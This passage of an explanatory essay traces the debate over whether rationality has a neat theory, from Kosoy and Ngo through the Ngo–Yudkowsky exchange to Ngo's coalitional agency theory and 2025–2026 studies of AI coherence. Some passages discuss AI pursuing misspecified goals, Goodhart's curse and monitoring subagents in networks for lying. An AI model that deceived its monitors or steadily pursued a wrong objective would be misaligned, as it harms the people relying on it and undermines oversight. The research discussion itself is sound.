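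Kosoy's argument depends on when people should expect a theory to be simple. They expect a simple theory of fundamental physics, but nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Africa is one arbitrary continent among all the continents on all planets, and an accurate description has to include the large amount of information needed to pick it out. In the same way, a human brain is one arbitrary mind, full of evolutionary accidents, while a theory of rationality covers all possible minds. Kosoy added that people use rationality to discover the laws of physics. She considered it even more fundamental than physics, and so expected its foundations to be simple.

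In her review of Ngo's essay, she described science as a tower. Mathematics is useful on every floor, but the models on higher floors are less accurate or have more quantities to measure. She gave rationality its own tower, with AIXI as part of the foundation. Limits on computing power also belong in the foundation if they are general enough. For instance, the type of computer hardly affects whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it does affect whether the algorithm takes 245n³ steps, so the second question belongs on a higher, messier floor.

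Ngo found the argument from Occam's razor somewhat persuasive, but replied that it seemed more to restate the disagreement. He wrote that most human reasoning isn't like mathematics, and that people link vague concepts and recognise useful patterns in ways that nobody is close to formalising. Kosoy denied that she was only restating her view, since she had derived it from Occam's razor. Ngo answered that people can use mathematics to analyse noughts and crosses, although mathematics is much more complex than the game. He expected her to find this answer unsatisfactory and left the rest for a later post.

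The noughts and crosses example rebuts one step of the argument, because it shows that something people use to understand a subject can be more complicated than the subject. It doesn't affect Kosoy's point that a theory of all minds can leave out the accidental details of any particular mind. But such a theory may not be informative, just as a simple theory of continents explains very little about the coastline of Africa.

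Another commenter, whom Ngo's essay had persuaded, objected that "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". The usual way to multiply two 2×2 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 8 multiplications. Volker Strassen found a less obvious way that takes 7. Applied repeatedly, it multiplies n×n matrices in roughly n^2.81 steps instead of n³. Later methods reduced this to about n^2.4 but are far more complicated. The best algorithms for intelligence might likewise be complicated.

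Kosoy replied that either some fairly simple method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible speed, or better methods get more complicated without limit. She thought mathematicians could probably prove which is true, and that either way they would then understand the problem in the sense she cared about. The distinction between a simple theory and a simple algorithm is good, but the proof may not exist, or people may not be able to find it.

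Ngo didn't think he needed a specific theory of why intelligence resists formalisation. He regarded his view as default scepticism, since most things aren't formalisable. He conceded that someone who thinks most things are formalisable could reasonably start from the opposite default. But realists on LessWrong also believed that some existing formalisms were useful, which is a much more specific claim and needs more evidence.

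One commenter compared realists to early astronomers who assumed that planets move in circles. Those astronomers were wrong, but the people who found the right laws were their intellectual heirs, while astronomers who expected exceptions everywhere had nothing to work on. Ngo agreed about planets, but replied that sociologists studying happiness, or investors studying start-ups, can make progress by experiment while somebody else writes elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications. He thought that making a comparison with physics was itself a very good example of realism about rationality.

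Ngo's default, that most things aren't formalisable, is a convincing reason to doubt a particular formalism such as AIXI, but a less convincing reason to doubt the whole project. In 2018 he described himself as quite optimistic about using mathematics to describe things in general, which fits awkwardly with this default.

### Whether a neat theory would help

Someone could accept Kosoy's simple theory and still doubt that it would make AI safe. The wiki page *Something like realism about rationality* separates doubts about whether such a theory exists from doubts about whether it would help. It attributes to Ngo the view that there is no neat theory to discover, and to Shah the view that having one wouldn't help to align AGI. This doesn't quite fit Shah's argument, which assumes the theory will be imprecise. The page therefore suggests an additional premise, that even a precise theory may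 be hard to extend by two or more levels when people apply it to AI they didn't build with it. That premise would support Shah's conclusion by itself. It also fits machine learning well, since developers train neural networks rather than derive them from a theory of rationality.

Conversely, one commenter worked on agent foundations without believing in a true rationality, a true decision theory or even a true notion of intelligence. They were still confused about the things people use those words to describe, and thought safety research looked fairly hopeless while they remained confused.

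Demski believed that people would eventually understand rationality well enough to build an agent from the ground up. For safety, though, he thought it more important that a theory let them predict roughly what an agent will do before anyone runs it. These predictions would have to be more approximate, because nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn in a complex situation.

Kosoy went further and argued that predicting a powerful agent exactly usually takes about as much intelligence or computing power as the agent has. She hoped instead for proofs that an AI has certain safety properties. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program always puts a list in order without knowing what the list will contain. People can therefore be certain of one property without being able to predict the details. This answers Shah's demand for precision better than kin selection does.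 His reply about security still applies, since a proof protects people only if the system they build satisfies the proof's assumptions.

Kosoy expected the theory to help AI engineers the way complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute, helps algorithm designers. Designers who know that a problem takes exponential time look for small or special cases instead of a general solution. For safety, she compared the theory's role to that of complexity theory in cryptography, where theorists work out what guarantees a protocol can offer and engineers make sure that the real system meets the theorists' assumptions. Even those guarantees usually depend on the unproved assumption that certain problems are hard.

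Kosoy used aircraft design to explain why safety in particular requires the foundations. Designers need mechanics if the wings might break, and chemistry if the fuel might explode. She traced the danger from AI to Goodhart's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest score to be one that the score overrates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the estimate of each plan's value contains a random, normally distributed error. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With only 10 plans, the figure is about 1.5. The problem doesn't depend on any particular hardware or type of computation, so Kosoy concluded that preventing it requires the general theory of rationality.

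That conclusion doesn't follow just because the problem is general. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may find that they teach only what is on the test. It can change the test or send someone to watch the lessons, and it needs no general theory of optimisation to do either. Kosoy could answer that the school can observe the damage and try again, and that its inspectors are about as clever as its teachers. People dealing with a much more intelligent AI might have neither advantage.

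## What happened to the claim after 2020

Ngo was still sceptical of realism about rationality in September 2021, when he debated Yudkowsky about AI risk. They disagreed, among other things, about how well a theory of ideal agents predicts what real agents do. By 2025 Ngo had left OpenAI, changed his mind about realism and begun work on his own mathematical theory of agency.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

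In a text chat with Ngo on 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe depended heavily on consequentialism, by which he meant choosing actions for their outcomes. The technical version is expected utility theory, which, like Bayesian decision theory, uses the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected value. An agent that follows this rule prefers a 90% chance of something worth 10 to a 50% chance of something worth 16, because the first has an expected value of 9 and the second 8.

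Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, come to plan in roughly this way. He expected the pattern to carry over to new situations because it is simple, writing that "the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple." His example was that people went to the moon, although evolution had shaped them to run around the savanna.

Ngo pointed out that people often follow concepts such as honour, or an instinct not to kill, without seeing them as means to an end. Yudkowsky replied that people are bad at noticing their own consequentialism, but that this doesn't show they lack it. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any apparent exception can be explained as unnoticed consequentialism.

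Ngo therefore asked what the theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky said new predictions were rare, because people had usually already reached the same conclusions on shallower grounds. For example, if a regulation stops somebody from making money one way, the theory predicts they will look for another. Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he thought that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that falsifiable predictions were about the only reliable protection against this.

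Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who declines to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made the lack of predictions a more serious problem.

Ngo made the stronger argument in this exchange, at least when the theory has to support a conclusion as specific as catastrophe. People do want some things more than others, but so does someone with circular preferences, who isn't maximising expected utility.

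Ngo and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from an earlier forecast. Yudkowsky had long written about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent. Deep learning then produced powerful systems without it. Yudkowsky thought his argument had been correct about its own subject, and that something else had happened first. Ngo replied that the argument had relied on the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. He thought the claims about consequentialism needed a similar premise. On this view, a theory of ideal agents can be entirely correct and still be of little help in understanding the AI that people will have to deal with.

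After the transcript appeared, the alignment researcher John Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo had asked for. Bacteria can often convert one chemical into another and back. Wentworth predicted that, at any given time, one should be able to assign a value to each chemical, and to the cell's energy supply, such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. A cell that kept converting A into B and back, using energy each time, would violate this prediction. Wentworth knew of no experiments that settled the question, and he expected exceptions in the networks cells use for signalling. Ngo called the example very useful and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to narrow the disagreement.

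In the same discussion, Ngo compared applying expected utility theory to AI with applying fluid dynamics to the economy. The equations don't apply just because money flows and markets can be turbulent. He considered expected utility well defined only in very limited, artificial settings. Yudkowsky thought the right question was how anyone knows that a real system ends up close to the abstraction, but Ngo wanted to ask first, "Does the abstraction even make sense?" He had expressed much the same doubt about perfect rationality in 2020.

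### Ngo's change of position

MIRI gave up agent foundations before Ngo announced that he had come to accept something like realism. In early 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. That June it reported that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, was leaving to work independently. It explained that AI had advanced quickly and that Yudkowsky and Soares had become much more pessimistic about getting significant results from this kind of work in time. This reason was closer to Shah's doubt that the theory would arrive soon enough to affect real systems, and MIRI didn't say that intelligence had turned out to lack a theory.

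Other people continued the research. In *Agent foundations*, a LessWrong post of 17 August 2025, Alex Altair tried to explain why outsiders find the field so puzzling. Its researchers want to understand something in the real world, but their methods are almost entirely mathematical or philosophical. Altair found it hard even to think of an experiment relevant to his current work.

An anonymous critic replied that mathematicians produce countless elegant structures, almost none of which describe anything real, and that only regular contact with experiments can show which ones do. The critic added that researchers could already test their ideas on humans and existing AI models. The critic also quoted Ngo's earlier reply to the comparison with early astronomers, in which he warned that sociologists studying happiness could waste a long time on elegant equations.

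Ngo then joined the thread, in September or October 2025. He wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years and that he now basically endorsed "something very close to what I was calling 'rationality realism'". He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics. This reverses the view the critic had just quoted, and much of what Ngo had said in the 2018 conversation where he compared morality to taste in food.

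Ngo added that he would need to reread the 2018 post to work out exactly how close his current position was. The comment is therefore good evidence that his view changed a lot, but not that he now accepts all nine of the ideas he once listed. It also doesn't mention his 2020 definition of realism, which concerned only whether intelligence is well defined in the limit.

Ngo also endorsed a sentence in which another commenter, Kaarel, described a rich existing field of "thinking-studies" that includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Chomsky on syntax. Ngo preferred to call it the study of intelligent agency and wanted to add game theory. Kaarel did not expect the field to end in one final theory, and thought that even asking what a "theory of agents" would be like assumed a wrong answer. Ngo didn't say whether he agreed with this.

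When someone asked Ngo for a full account of the change, he did not have one. He linked to the closest thing he had and to a piece arguing that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research is better understood as one between science and engineering. His reasons are easier to see in the theory he had started to develop.

### Agents made of other agents

Earlier in 2025, Ngo had published a sketch of what he called a scale-free theory of intelligent agency. In such a theory, the same principles would describe parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country. He warned that the ideas were half-formed and that some parts might not make sense yet.

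Ngo started from two existing theories, expected utility theory and active inference. He thought expected utility theory worked well for single decisions between fixed options, but had trouble with agents that make many decisions and form new concepts over time. Active inference, which comes from neuroscience, treats the brain as a hierarchy of predictions and a goal as a belief so rigid that the agent changes the world to fit it. For example, someone who firmly predicts that they will be holding a cup reaches out and picks it up. Active inference includes expected utility theory as a special case if the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, and if one sets aside the value of gathering information.

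Ngo argued that active inference lacks an account of conflict between goals inside one agent. He proposed that agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, and that these consist of still smaller ones. He called this coalitional agency, and acknowledged that Marvin Minsky had published the basic idea in *The Society of Mind* in 1986.

His argument against the standard theory concerns what happens when agents combine. Under certain assumptions, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that if several expected utility maximisers form a larger one, its utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Ngo imagined Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible. If Alice gets a fraction a of the cake, Bob gets the rest, and Alice's interests have weight w, the combined agent maximises

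U = w·a + (1 − w)(1 − a)

With w = 0.51, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.51, an equal split scores 0.50 and giving Bob the whole cake scores 0.49, so Alice gets everything. With w = 0.49, Bob gets everything. An equal split is among the best options only when w is exactly 0.5, and then every other split is just as good.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the coin toss to both possible results. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out. The agents can't just average their utilities either, because each can lie about what it wants. Ngo therefore suggested that a coalition should adopt a procedure under which each member does best by acting honestly, such as letting one person cut the cake and the other choose. Since the members can't foresee every decision they will face, they should bargain over procedures instead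 of outcomes.

The cake example overstates the difficulty because it assumes that each extra slice is worth as much as the last. If utility instead grows with the square root of the share, the weighted average produces a compromise. Equal weights give an equal split, and a weight of 0.6 gives Alice about 69% of the cake. The problem of lying remains, and it is the stronger part of Ngo's argument.

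Other commenters doubted that agency looks the same at every scale. One pointed out that the cells of a body survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation among them, while the people in a community can prosper at one another's expense. Developers also usually train an AI model as a single unit. These examples suggest that some levels are special, which a scale-free theory would have to explain.

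Cole Wyeth, who defended AIXI as a standard for agents to approximate, made a broader objection. A basic chess engine, which searches possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula, is a useful agent with a clear goal and no smaller agents inside it. One approximation of AIXI has also learned a variety of games from scratch. Wyeth thought that strong enough pressure to perform well would turn the parts of anything into components serving one purpose, as has happened in the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of small organisms that behaves much like a single jellyfish.

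Ngo described the simplest agents in his hierarchy, such as one that only picks up a cup, as limited utility maximisers. But he thought that all the agents above them were held back mainly by the difficulty of forming new concepts. Such an agent, in his view, benefits from a part that can object to a clever plan without understanding it, because experience suggests that plans of that kind fail. He conceded that AIXI-like agents and coalitional agents "converge in the limit of optimality". Until then, he thought, coalitional agency would describe realistic agents much better, including significantly superhuman ones. AIXI would become relevant only when an agent could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess.

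If the two kinds of agent converge, they presumably converge on something, and Ngo had doubted something close to this in 2020. But he still didn't think that studying the limit would teach people much about real agents, as he had argued in "Against strong bayesianism". When Wyeth pressed him, he said that the robustness he had in mind was not yet a theoretical concept, so the concession is tentative. Wyeth later became less confident that Bayesian reasoning is a complete theory of intelligence, though he remained unconvinced by coalitional agency.

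Other changes are clearer. In 2018 Ngo had used the messiness of minds as evidence against a neat theory, and had suggested that a much smarter version of himself might still be "weirdly modular", but the theory was now about those modules. In 2020 he had wanted conceptual work to draw less on mathematics and more on cognitive science. He was now mostly trying to extend mathematical frameworks, though one of them came from neuroscience.

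Ngo had once objected that theories of evolution don't help anyone build better birds, but his new plan included a use for the theory he wanted to pursue. Researchers would look inside neural networks for the patterns of interaction it predicts, identify the smaller agents, and monitor them for signs of lying or unusual behaviour. He hoped that knowing which of the largest subagents were active might predict, say, 80% of the variation in an AI's choices, and that the next level down might predict 80% of the remainder. Together the two levels would account for 96%, though these figures are only illustrative. Ngo said he would pursue the theory even if the later steps failed, because he thought fundamental knowledge was worth having. One reader expected current networks to be too messy to contain such a structure.

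### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Researchers have not yet found Ngo's hierarchy of agents in a neural network, but they have begun to measure how consistently existing AI models behave. These studies are more relevant to Yudkowsky's prediction that capable systems will come to resemble expected utility maximisers than to the question of whether perfect rationality is well defined, which they do not test.

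*Utility Engineering* (2025) supports that prediction. It tests whether a single utility function could account for a language model's choices across many scenarios. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit its choices, but if it prefers C to A instead, no utilities fit. More capable models appeared to have more coherent preferences. However, these were stated preferences, and a model that answers questions consistently may not act consistently during a long task.

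Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at tasks instead. They asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Both models have a total error of 4. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

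They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and well behind the best models of late 2026. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question, and used a separate version of the formula for multiple-choice answers.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned longer or took more actions. This could reflect difficulty, since harder questions usually take longer. To check, the team compared the longer half of repeated attempts at the same science question or software repair with the shorter half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time to one question about being disconnected.

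Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, which went up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

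Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against a simple version of Yudkowsky's prediction, but less than it may seem, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while the model becomes more consistent. If a larger model cuts its squared bias from 4 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 1, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. In the experiment with imitated optimisation, the larger models came closer to the target.

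Some of the inconsistency is also easy to remove by averaging. When the team averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. With a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, error-incoherence would fall from 80% for one answer to 50% for an average of four. An AI acting in the world often can't use this method, because it can't undo one attempt and try again.

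The team also offered a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of all systems that change over time optimise a fixed goal, so a model is unlikely to do so without considerable effort. But developers do work hard to train models to achieve goals, and a rare kind of system can become common when people select for it.

Finally, nearly all of these tasks had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believed that the models' training objectives matched the intended ones reasonably well. They worried that the opposite pattern would appear where developers reward the wrong thing. As models improved, most of their remaining errors would come from consistently pursuing the wrong objective, because their other errors would shrink.
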